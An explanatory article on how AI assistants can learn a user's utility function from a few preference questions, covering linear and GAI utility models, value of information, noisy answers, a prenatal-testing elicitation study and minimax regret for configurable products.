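# Learning a user's utility function from a few questions so that an AI assistant can choose well for them

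## How answers about preferences become constraints on a utility function

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, by asking them or watching what they choose, in enough detail to choose for them. Decision analysts use it with clients who face one large decision, marketing researchers use it to estimate how customers value a product's features, and computer scientists build it into recommender systems and AI assistants. An assistant that books hotels needs information about how its user weighs a quiet room against a short walk to the conference. Few users could put a number on that tradeoff, but most can say which of two hotels they prefer. Elicitation methods turn these answers into mathematical statements about the user's preferences and aim to reach a good decision with as few answers as possible.

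### Utility functions

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the person prefers the option with the higher expected number. The comparison uses expected numbers because most options have uncertain outcomes. For example, a flight with a tight connection is a lottery over arrival times, and its expected utility is the sum of each arrival time's utility multiplied by its probability.

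John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they prefer lottery A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into A and B in the same proportion doesn't change which they prefer (independence). The person doesn't need to know the function's values for the theorem to hold.

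The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. A query (a question to the user about their preferences) that compares a sure outcome with such a lottery is called a standard gamble. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of slides for a computer science course, describes a car buyer who is indifferent between one car and a lottery with an 85% chance of their favourite car and a 15% chance of their least favourite, which means the first car has a utility of 0.85.

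The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every comparison between options unchanged. The person's choices therefore can't reveal the scale or the origin, so an elicitation method fixes both by convention and uses its queries to learn the rest.

### Linear utility and what it assumes

Measuring outcomes one at a time is hopeless once they have several attributes. Ten attributes with five levels each already make almost ten million outcomes. The usual way out is a linear utility, a weighted sum of the option's attributes:

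u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or w·x for short.

The scores x come from a catalogue or a description, and the assistant must learn the weights w. Doubling all the weights would not change any choice, so *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) and *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) both require the weights to sum to 1. With two attributes, the assistant then has to learn only one number.

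A linear utility can represent some curvature through the scores it gives to the levels of each attribute. In one of Boutilier's examples, engine power runs from 150 to 350 horsepower, and 280 horsepower scores 0.7, a little above the 0.65 that a straight line would give. But the sum cannot represent interactions between attributes. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard account of when a utility function can be split into separate attributes. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, bases the method on preferential independence, the condition that how someone ranks the levels of one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

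When options are uncertain, the requirement is stricter. Boutilier's exact test is that the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken alone, the same probabilities. Suppose one lottery offers an even chance of a hotel that is quiet and close or one that is noisy and far away, and another offers an even chance of quiet and far or noisy and close. Both give a 50% chance of quiet and a 50% chance of close, so someone with a linear utility must be indifferent between them. A traveller who can put up with one drawback but dreads having both will prefer the second lottery, so no set of weights can describe their preferences.

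Many real people would fail this test. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, concede that linearity may be too restrictive when the attributes are ordinary catalogue properties, and they point to models that give a separate weight to chosen combinations of attributes. Researchers still use the linear form largely because it is convenient. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) explains that the optimisation software for problems with very many possible solutions often cannot handle non-linear functions, though it also cites psychological research in support of linear models. If a user's utility is not linear in the attributes, further answers will identify the best-fitting linear weights, but the recommendation can still be wrong.

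### Why nobody elicits the whole function

Classical decision analysis tried to measure the utility function completely, which takes many questions even with the additive structure. In the procedure in Boutilier's slides, the analyst first uses standard gambles to score each attribute's levels between its best and worst, then uses two gambles per attribute over whole outcomes to find the weights. Ten attributes with five levels each would take 30 gambles for the levels and 20 for the weights, and the client must name an exact probability in each one.

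In *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani criticizes this tradition because its questions are hard to answer and their precision is often unnecessary. *Preference Programming* adds that people who have to state their preferences more precisely than they feel them may end up distrusting the result. Work on AI systems mostly takes this point for granted. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) says that asking users to report utilities directly is typically too demanding, and instead uses pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two options the user prefers.

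Even easy questions get unreliable answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a single available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided the group. Answers to numerical questions are also prone to anchoring. Boutilier describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then bid for wine and chocolate in a mock auction. Executives whose digits were above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than those whose digits were below 50.

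Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, observe that good and even optimal decisions are possible without complete utility information. An assistant choosing among three hotels only needs to know which is best, and a wide range of weights may put the same hotel first.

### One answer as an inequality

Suppose a user with weights w says that they prefer option x to option y. If the answer is correct, then w·x ≥ w·y, which is the same as

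w·(x − y) ≥ 0.

This is a preference constraint. It depends only on the difference between the two options and gives only the sign of the difference in utility, so the answer doesn't show how much better x is. The weights for which the two options tie form a flat boundary through the space of possible weights, and the answer rules out everything on one side. The feasible set is the set of all utility functions consistent with the answers so far. With linear utility, each new answer cuts this set along a flat boundary, so it is always a region with flat faces.

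Other kinds of evidence also give inequalities. A user who picks one item from a list of five implicitly prefers it to the other four, which gives four constraints. In a classical standard gamble, the user states the exact probability at which they are indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery, which gives the utility itself. If the system fixes the probability and asks only for a yes or no, the answer gives a bound on that utility. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, ask whether the user prefers outcome x for certain to a lottery with probability λ of the best outcome and 1 − λ of the worst. A yes means u(x) ≥ λ. They set λ at the midpoint of the range still possible for u(x), so that either answer halves the range.

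Comparisons rarely divide the possible weights so evenly. Escamocher and colleagues describe a choice among three rented houses, scored on rent, distance from the centre and number of bedrooms, with higher scores better. The first house scores (12.7, 5, 3), the second (13, 3, 2) and the third (10.5, 3, 2). If the user prefers the first to the second, their weights must satisfy −0.3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ ≥ 0. Only someone who puts more than about three-quarters of their total weight on rent could violate this, so the answer removes just 3% of the possible weights. It is still enough to choose the first house, because the third is no better than the second on any criterion.

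The idea of deciding with partly known weights predates its use in AI assistants. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) describes weights and scores by the sets they belong to, and works backwards to the weights from directly stated preferences among the alternatives. The same group built the method into a program called ARIADNE for the US Office of Naval Research. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) explains that an ARIADNE user could give a weight as a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4, or rank a few alternatives and let linear programming (optimisation under linear inequalities) find the bounds on the weights that the ranking implied. One of its worked examples has four alternatives and two weights, one between 0.65 and 0.8 and the other between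 0.2 and 0.35. The best alternative scores at least 0.734 and no other can score more than 0.72, so the choice is clear without exact weights. Sage and White expected users to have a trained decision analyst beside them, which an AI assistant's users will not have.

### What a question is worth

A small example shows how an assistant can choose its own questions. A user's utility for a hotel is w × quiet + (1 − w) × closeness, and the assistant knows only that w lies between 0 and 1. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions before any answer, that treats every value of w as equally likely. The average value of w is therefore 0.5, which gives each of the three hotels the expected utility in the fourth column below. Hotel B has the highest, 0.60, so it is the best choice for now.

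| Hotel | Quiet | Closeness | Expected utility before asking | After the answer "A" | After the answer "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.713 | 0.363 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.713 |

Now the assistant asks, "A or C?" Hotel A scores 0.8 higher than hotel C on quiet and 0.7 lower on closeness, so the answer "A" means 0.8w − 0.7(1 − w) ≥ 0, or w ≥ 0.467. The posterior, the distribution of w after the answer, is then uniform from 0.467 to 1, with an average of 0.733. Hotel A becomes the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.713. If the user says "C" instead, w lies below 0.467 and averages 0.233, and hotel C is the best choice, also at 0.713. Either answer raises the expected utility of the best choice from 0.60 to 0.713, so the question is worth 0.113.

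That number is the question's value of information: the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer. To calculate it, Vendrov and colleagues take each possible answer, find the highest expected utility available after it, weight that by the probability of the answer, add up, and subtract the highest expected utility available now. The result is never negative so long as the assistant's probabilities are consistent, because it could always ignore what it hears. A question that would leave the choice unchanged whatever the reply has a value of zero, however much the reply would teach the assistant about the user. (Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the utility function, would still give such a question credit.)

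The other two comparisons are worth slightly less, 0.105 for "A or B?" and 0.107 for "B or C?". So the best opening question is "A or C?", which leaves out the hotel that the assistant would currently book.

An assistant that knew w exactly would achieve 0.721 on average, only 0.007 more than it gets from one answer. After one answer, it still fails to recommend the best hotel to users with w between 0.467 and 0.571, who say "A" but would have been happiest in B. Their loss, the amount by which the recommended option falls short of their best one, is at most 0.073. This case is easy because it has only three hotels and one unknown weight. A catalogue of thousands of hotels described by twenty attributes would need more questions.

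### Answers that may be wrong

So far every answer has been a hard constraint, as is standard in the geometric branch of the field. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that one true utility function exists and that neither the user nor the system makes an error. Hard constraints make any mistake permanent. Escamocher and colleagues point out that a single wrong answer can exclude the true weights from the feasible set and lead to a very bad recommendation.

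Suppose a user mostly wants to be close to the conference, with w = 0.2. Hotel C is best for them at 0.74, followed by B at 0.60 and A at 0.34. The assistant asks "A or C?" and the user taps "A" by accident, so the assistant concludes that w is at least 0.467. It then asks "A or B?" and the user correctly answers "B", which means w is at most 0.571. B has the highest utility for every w between those two values, so the assistant books B, and the user gets 0.14 less utility than C would have given them. The question "B or C?" would have revealed the mistake, but the assistant has no reason to ask it, because every value of w it still considers possible implies the answer "B".

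The alternative is to let an answer shift probabilities without ruling anything out. In the logistic model, which in the case of two options is also known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a user with weights w says they prefer x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x − w·y)/τ)).

The temperature τ sets how noisy the answers are. When the two options have equal utility, the probability of either answer is one half. As the gap in utility grows relative to τ, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, and as τ approaches zero, the model becomes the hard constraint again. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each w by the probability that someone with that w would give the observed answer, and rescaling so that the total is 1.

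With τ = 0.1 in the hotel example, a user with w = 0.2 would answer "A" rather than "C" only 2% of the time. Hearing "A" cuts the probability of w = 0.2 to about a thirtieth of its previous value but leaves it above zero, so later answers can raise it again. A user with w = 0.45 is close to indifferent and would answer "A" 44% of the time, so the same answer hardly counts against that value. Noise also makes questions less valuable. The value of "A or C?" falls from 0.113 to 0.102.

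The logistic model assumes that response noise, the tendency of people to give answers that do not match their own utility function, causes frequent errors when options are close in utility and rare errors when they are far apart. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the same assumption about near-ties in a different mathematical form. The kidney study gives this assumption some support. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on comparisons they rated as difficult, and a constant error rate would not produce the gap between 99% and 86%. However, they identified controversial pairs by disagreement between participants, which is only a rough guide to how close the options were for any one participant. They also found that statistical models fitted to the same person's answers in different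 sessions made significantly different predictions. Some of the instability may therefore come from people changing how they decide, which neither a hard constraint nor a logistic curve around one fixed w describes.

A probabilistic approach needs someone to supply the prior, and its updates can be too slow for a live conversation. Escamocher and colleagues propose a less demanding compromise. Their program draws a large random sample of possible sets of weights, counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts, and works with the sets that have the fewest contradictions or nearly the fewest. Suppose the user errs one time in ten, and a wrong set of weights disagrees with the true set on ten of the queries. The wrong set will then collect eight more contradictions than the true one on average, so a few mistaken answers do not eliminate the true weights.

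### The elicitation loop

Whichever treatment of answers a system uses, it goes through the same cycle, which Viappiani sets out in general form:

1. State what is known about the user's utility function, as a feasible set or as a prior.
2. Choose a query and put it to the user.
3. Update the feasible set or the distribution with the answer.
4. Stop if a stopping condition holds, and otherwise return to step 2.
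5. Recommend the option that is best given what is now known.

If the system uses a probability distribution in step 1, it can recommend the option with the highest expected utility and pick queries by their value of information. A system with only a feasible set has no probabilities to average over, so it usually looks for the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's maximum regret is the largest loss it could have under any utility function in the set. When a system learns from observed behaviour, the user's own choices replace the query in step 2.

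Ideally, the system would plan its whole sequence of questions in advance, since a question that is useless alone may make a very good second question possible. Braziunas and Boutilier describe such a plan as very difficult to compute, and like most of the field, they settle for looking one question ahead.

Stopping conditions vary more. A system may stop because one option is best under every utility function it still considers possible, because the potential loss has fallen below some threshold, or because the user is tired of answering. In the hotel example, once the user has said "A", the best remaining query, "A or B?", is worth about 0.007. If answering is more trouble to the user than that, the assistant should book hotel A.

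## Prenatal testing: choosing the question with the highest expected benefit

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, extended the reasoning in the hotel example from three options and one unknown weight to a medical decision with 108 nominal outcomes, and tested it on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women. Their program starts from a prior learned from earlier patients, asks each new patient the question with the highest value of information, and stops once the expected loss from its recommendation is small. Two years later, Boutilier wrote in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that researchers had hardly explored how to weigh the effort of answering questions against decision quality, and named this work as the chief exception.

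### The decision and the age-35 rule

In 2000, chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis were the two tests that could diagnose a chromosomal abnormality such as Down syndrome during pregnancy. Doctors can do CVS earlier, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage. A pregnant woman chooses one of the tests or neither, sees any result, and then decides whether to end the pregnancy. A strategy is a plan for both decisions, such as "have amniocentesis, and end the pregnancy only if the result is positive".

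Five attributes describe the outcome:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Testing | none, CVS, amniocentesis |
| Fetus | unaffected, Down syndrome |
| Loss of the pregnancy | none, miscarriage, termination |
| Knowledge of the fetus's status | none, accurate, inaccurate |
| Later successful pregnancy | yes, no |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, though only about 70 are at all likely to occur. The last attribute, whether a birth follows a lost pregnancy, is a long-term outcome, and *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice* (1999), a study of 72 women in San Francisco, concluded that long-term outcomes matter most.

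A linear utility function would need far fewer numbers than one per outcome, but it doesn't fit this decision. It adds up weighted values for separate attributes, so it can't express that the value of a later pregnancy depends on what happened to this one. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study of the same choice, points out that a woman who has miscarried will generally want to conceive again, while a woman who hasn't may or may not. Measuring every outcome separately is slow. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) put the pace of such interviews at around 10 outcomes an hour, so 70 would take about seven hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

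Doctors avoided the problem by applying one rule to everybody. Guidelines recommended offering the tests only to women who were 35 or older or had a similarly high risk. *Down Syndrome*, a clinical review from 2000, explains that the cutoff is 35 because the prevalence of Down syndrome in the second trimester at that age (1 in 270) comes close to the estimated risk of losing the fetus through amniocentesis (1 in 200). Comparing the risks this way makes sense only for a woman who considers the two outcomes about equally bad.

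In *Decision Analysis of Prenatal Testing for Chromosomal Disorders*, Harris, Washington and colleagues (2001) recalculated the expected value of testing with preference scores from pregnant women. Testing had a higher expected value than not testing from the age of 30 when they counted only miscarriage and chromosomal abnormalities, and at every age when they counted a comprehensive range of outcomes. They also found that the best choice depended much more on a patient's preferences than on the probability of any outcome.

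Testing everyone would still be wrong for some women. In a database of 55 complete utility functions, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues found that only four of the 18 sensible strategies were ever best. One of these, having no test, suited women who were relatively unworried about having a child with Down syndrome. The other three suited, respectively, women who were very worried about that, women who feared it and aborting a healthy fetus equally, and women who mainly feared aborting a healthy fetus and wanted to know early. The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions are crude. The best strategy changed with age for some women but not for others.

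A short interview may be enough, mainly because the program only has to identify which of these four strategies is best for the user, not learn all 70 utilities. In principle, two yes-or-no answers can distinguish four possibilities.

### A standard gamble with a yes-or-no answer

The utilities in this field run from 1, for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, to 0, for the woman's death. Researchers use death as the lower end because they presume it is equally bad for everyone, which lets them compare utilities between patients.

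In a typical medical standard gamble, an interviewer asks a patient to imagine having a health condition and to say whether she would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer repeats the question with different values of p until her answer changes. Most interviewers lower p in small steps, but some alternate between high and low values or halve the remaining range each time. Chajewska and colleagues cite research by Lenert and colleagues (1998) showing that the final utility depends on the sequence of probabilities. Answers are also least reliable near the point of indifference, where all of these procedures end.

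The new program picks one outcome o and one probability s, then asks the yes-or-no version of the gamble. The answer shows only whether U(o) is above or below s, which is called the split point because it splits the possible values of U(o) in two. The program never tries to find the exact value of U(o), and its next question will often be about a different outcome.

### Why average utilities are enough to choose a strategy

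The program's prior comes from the recorded utilities of earlier patients, so an assistant without such records would need another source. Chajewska and Koller model the population as a mixture of several types of people. Within each type, utilities follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its average, and the interview adds some random error. The records don't include each woman's type, so the learning algorithm alternates between estimating her probable type and re-estimating the types. It can also use records in which many outcomes are missing. On the prenatal data, a model with three types fitted best of those they tried, and models with a single type did substantially worse. However, they warn that the database was too small to treat the fitted models as the true structure of women's preferences.

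With a prior in hand, the program can already recommend something. For a patient with a known utility function u, the expected utility of a strategy σ is

EU(σ) = Σ P(o | σ) u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The probabilities P(o | σ) come from a medical model and depend on the patient's age. If u is uncertain, the program has to average this sum over all the utility functions she might have. Each utility appears in the sum only once, multiplied by a fixed probability, so the average of the sum is

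Σ P(o | σ) E[u(o)],

where E[u(o)] is the mean utility of outcome o. The program can therefore replace every unknown utility with its mean and solve the decision as though those means were the truth. It works backwards through a tree of decisions and chance events, taking a weighted average at each chance event and the best branch at each decision.

This holds however wide the distribution is, and whether or not the utilities are correlated. Two patients with the same mean utilities should get the same recommendation now, even if the program has very little uncertainty about one patient's utilities and a great deal about the other's. But a question is more likely to change the recommendation for the second patient.

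### Where to put the split point

To choose a question, the program searches for the outcome and split point s with the highest value of information, calculated as in the hotel example. This search is difficult because s can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions about each outcome.

An invented example shows why the program can ignore nearly all of them. Suppose only one outcome's utility, u, is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under strategy A, that outcome has probability 0.2, and A's expected utility is 0.72 + 0.2u. Strategy B avoids the outcome and has an expected utility of 0.80. The mean of u is 0.5, so A is the better choice for now, with an expected utility of 0.82. The two strategies tie at u = 0.4.

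| Split point s | Value of asking "is u above s?" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

The best split point is 0.4, where the two strategies are equally good. Splitting at 0.5 would reduce uncertainty about u the most, because it halves the range, but its expected benefit is slightly lower. A patient with u = 0.45 would answer "below" and get strategy B, although A is better for her. Splitting at 0.4 gives A to her and everyone else between 0.4 and 0.5, and changes nothing for the other patients.

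Chajewska and colleagues prove that the same argument works in general. Suppose the two strategies that the program would recommend after the two answers tie at a value other than the split point. Moving the split point to that value gives a better strategy to the patients in between, and choosing the strategies again after the move can't make the result worse. The question with the highest expected benefit therefore always has its split point where two strategies tie.

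There could still be many ties. Call a strategy viable for an outcome if it is best for at least one value of that outcome's utility, and suppose there are m viable strategies. Checking every pair would take on the order of m² calculations, but at most 2m − 1 split points need checking. As the split point moves from 0 to 1, the mean utility of the patients on each side of it rises steadily. On each side, a strategy's expected utility is a linear function of that mean, and two lines cross at most once, so a strategy that stops being the best on one side never becomes the best on that side again.

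The second proposition in the paper limits m itself. A complete strategy specifies what to do at every decision in the tree, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The number of viable ones cannot exceed the number of nodes in the tree. To see why, think of the value of each node as a function of the single utility under discussion:

- At the end of a path, this function is one straight line.
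- At a chance event, it is a weighted average of the branches, and its slope changes only where the slope of some branch changes.
- At a decision, it is the maximum of the branches. All these functions curve upwards, so each straight piece can appear in the maximum only once.

The number of straight pieces therefore never exceeds the total in the branches below, and each viable strategy needs its own piece. The program has to go through the whole tree anyway to find the best strategy, so the extra work is manageable.

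The calculation looks only one question ahead, because Chajewska and colleagues consider it intractable to take all future questions into account.

### When one answer says something about other outcomes

So far, the program has treated the utilities of different outcomes as independent. That is unrealistic, because a woman's utilities for two outcomes that both involve a child with Down syndrome are probably related. If the prior is a Gaussian with correlations, learning one utility shifts the means of the correlated ones in proportion to its distance from its own mean. For example, if two utilities have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6, finding that one is 0.1 above its mean raises the estimate of the other by 0.06. A strategy's expected utility is still a linear function of the utility being asked about, so the search for ties works as before.

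This no longer works after the first answer. Learning that U(o) ≥ s cuts off part of the bell curve, so the distribution is no longer Gaussian and the means of the other utilities no longer change linearly. The program therefore replaces the truncated distribution of U(o) with the best-fitting Gaussian. It combines this with the original rule linking U(o) to the other utilities, which gives a new Gaussian over all the outcomes. When the prior is a mixture of types, the program merges them into one Gaussian to choose a question, then uses the answer to update the probability that the patient belongs to each type.

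These shortcuts affect only which question comes next. A bad approximation could waste a patient's time, but the program uses the exact distribution to decide when to stop.

### Stopping when the expected loss is small

After each answer, the program estimates the patient's expected loss if it stopped asking questions. It draws a large random sample of utility functions from the posterior, finds the best decision for each, and averages the losses. If the average is below a threshold fixed in advance, the interview ends.

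The rule has an advantage over the 1998 study because it uses an estimate of how good the advice is for the person who has just answered. The study had no such estimate. It grouped recorded utility functions by their best strategies and sorted new patients into the groups with a fixed tree of questions. A threshold on expected loss is also easy to interpret, since a loss of 0.02 on this scale is as bad for the patient as moving two percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst.

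### The test on recorded preferences

The 51 utility functions came from interviews at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Chajewska and colleagues divided them into five groups, learned the prior from four, treated the women in the fifth as new patients, and then rotated the groups. They repeated this for every maternal age, and the ranges in the table show how the results varied across ages.

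| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Worst loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The averages are impressive next to an interview of several hours. Before the first question, the program's estimate of the loss from its recommendation was much higher than the true loss, because the prior was so broad. The estimate then fell towards the true loss but usually stayed above it, so the program tended to ask too many questions and rarely too few. The questions should also have been fairly easy to answer, because the first split point was on average 0.41 away from the woman's true utility, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13.

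The figure of 108 outcomes overstates the saving. According to Chajewska and Koller, each woman in this database had rated only 22 outcomes, so a fairer comparison is with 22 full standard gambles, each a series of questions. The new program's advantage over the 1998 method is less clear than its advantage over a full interview. Chajewska and colleagues report a similar loss with far fewer questions at the looser threshold, and a much lower loss at the tighter one. But the two question trees printed in the 1998 study, for teenagers and for 45-year-olds, never need more than six questions, while the new program averaged 5.9 to 9.0 questions at the threshold of 0.02.

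The answers to the program's questions came from the stored utilities rather than from patients, so they were always consistent and correct. This matters because the program treats each answer as a hard constraint and cannot recover from a wrong one. Split points far from indifference make mistakes less likely, but real patients can also misread a description or get tired. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the prior as a check, so that if a patient's answers would be very unusual for the population, the system can ask her a few extra questions to find out whether she made an error or really is unusual.

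The stored utilities may not have been the women's true ones either. If the order of probabilities in a standard gamble changes the result, the recorded utilities partly reflect the interviewer's procedure, and that error carries over to both the prior and the measured losses. The same women had also rated the same 22 outcomes on a visual analog scale, where a person marks a point on a line between the worst and best outcomes. The two methods are known to give such different values that Chajewska and Koller treated the two sets of utilities as separate databases. A strategy with almost no loss under one set could have a large loss under the other.

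Another weakness of standard gambles is that they assume people take probabilities at face value. A patient who gives a 1% chance of death more weight than 1% will refuse lotteries she should accept given her own utilities, so the gamble will overstate how much she likes the certain outcome. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduces a method that avoids this problem by comparing lotteries with each other, though it usually takes a few more questions.

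The sample was small and probably not typical. The 51 women were split into five groups, so each prior was learned from about 41 women and tested on the other 10 or so. The original study had 70 women, but Chajewska and Koller excluded the 19 who had not completed the interview, some of whom may have been the patients who most needed a shorter one. There were too few women to learn a separate prior for each age, so the test used the same distribution of preferences for a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old and varied only their medical risks.

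The small sample also explains why the reported results use a Gaussian prior without correlations, so they don't test the mixture of types or the approximation for correlated utilities. With a richer prior, the system might have needed fewer questions, since an answer about miscarriage would have given information about every outcome that includes one. It might also have done worse, because 41 women is a small sample for estimating how dozens of utilities vary together.

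The worst losses are a more serious problem than the limits of the sample. At the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28 in utility from the program's recommendation, which is like moving 28 percentage points of probability from a healthy birth to her own death. Even at the threshold of 0.02, the worst loss was more than four times that amount. The stopping rule allows such losses because it uses expected loss, an average over all the utility functions that could have produced the same answers, weighted by how common they were among earlier patients. Rare preferences have little weight in that average, so the program may stop before asking the question that would have revealed them. Benabbou and Perny later combined elicitation with the step-by-step solution of a decision tree in a similar way, but they used a feasible set of additive utility functions instead of a prior, and their algorithm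 has performance guarantees.

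## Apartments and product configuration: decisions that limit the worst case

The prenatal program could average over possible utility functions because it had records of earlier patients. A website that lists apartments or rents out cars may have no such records, and a prior invented by its designers could be badly wrong. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) shows how a system can choose questions and make recommendations using only constraints on the user's utility function. The system recommends the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. This gives the user a guarantee that averaging cannot, provided all their answers were correct.

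### Pairwise, maximum and minimax regret

Let W be the feasible set. The pairwise regret of recommending x when the user could have had y is the most by which y could turn out to be better:

R(x, y, W) = max over u in W of [u(y) − u(x)].

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise regret against its strongest rival:

MR(x, W) = max over y of R(x, y, W).

The minimax regret of the feasible set is the lowest maximum regret that any option achieves:

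MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x, W).

This is like a game in which the system makes a recommendation and an opponent then picks the utility function in W that makes it look worst. "Regret" here measures how much utility the user could lose because the system has incomplete information about their preferences, not how the user feels.

In the hotel example, hotel A has utility 0.2 + 0.7w, hotel B always has 0.6, and hotel C has 0.9 − 0.8w. Before the assistant asks any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1.

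| Recommended hotel | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | – | 0.80 |

B is the safest first choice, with a maximum regret (the largest possible loss from choosing it) of 0.30. If the user then says they prefer A to C, A becomes the safest choice because its maximum regret drops to 0.073, while B's stays at 0.30 because w could still be 1. The opposite answer makes C the safest choice, also at 0.073. Averaging gave the same recommendations, but this method uses no probabilities.

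People often confuse minimax regret with maximin, an older and more pessimistic rule that picks the option with the highest guaranteed utility. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, separates them with three options and three possible utility functions:

| Option | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Utility under u₃ | Lowest utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
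| D₁ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D₂ | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Maximin selects D₃ because its utility never falls below 2, even though a user with u₁ or u₂ would get 5 or 6 less from it than from their best option. Minimax regret selects D₂, whose utility is never more than 1 below that of the best option.

### Finding the safest option among billions

A system can fill in the whole table for three hotels, but Boutilier and colleagues wanted to handle products that a customer assembles from parts, with too many options to list. Their car-rental problem has 26 attributes and about 62 billion combinations, and their house-buying problem has 20 attributes and about 48 million. Hard constraints rule out combinations that don't exist, such as a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine.

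As in the prenatal decision, a linear utility doesn't fit, because a pool is worth more with a fence around the yard, and a small yard matters less next to a park. Boutilier and colleagues therefore use generalised additive independence (GAI), a model that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1967. It adds up utilities for small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

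where x_k now stands for the part of option x that belongs to group k. A user's preferences fit this form if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group, taken alone, the same probabilities. With one attribute per group, this is the condition for a linear utility. A single group containing every attribute could represent any utility function at all, but would save nothing. The house-buying model lies in between, with 29 groups of one to three attributes. It needs 160 numbers, where a table of every possible house would need 48 million.

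The grouping also makes regret easier to compute. If the system has a separate lower and upper bound for each of these numbers, it can compute the pairwise regret by taking the rival's upper bound minus the recommended option's lower bound in each group and adding up the results. A group in which both options have the same values contributes nothing. Suppose two cars differ only in their combination of size and luggage space, which is worth between 10 and 14 in the recommended car and between 12 and 17 in its rival. The pairwise regret is 17 − 10 = 7. Both cars have the same engine, so uncertainty about how the user values engines doesn't affect this regret.

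Finding the configuration with the smallest maximum regret still seems to require comparing every car with 62 billion rivals. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this with constraint generation, a standard technique in operations research:

1. Put one arbitrary configuration on a list of rivals.
2. Find the configuration with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list. The true minimax regret can't be lower than this figure, since a longer list could only raise it.
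3. Search all the configurations for the rival that gives this one the largest regret.
4. If that regret is higher than the figure from step 2, add the rival to the list and return to step 2. If it is the same, the current configuration is the answer.

For the hotels, suppose the list starts with A. Step 2 picks A, with a regret of 0, and step 3 finds that C could be better by 0.70. With A and C on the list, step 2 picks B, with a regret of 0.30. Step 3 finds no larger regret, so B never has to be added to the list.

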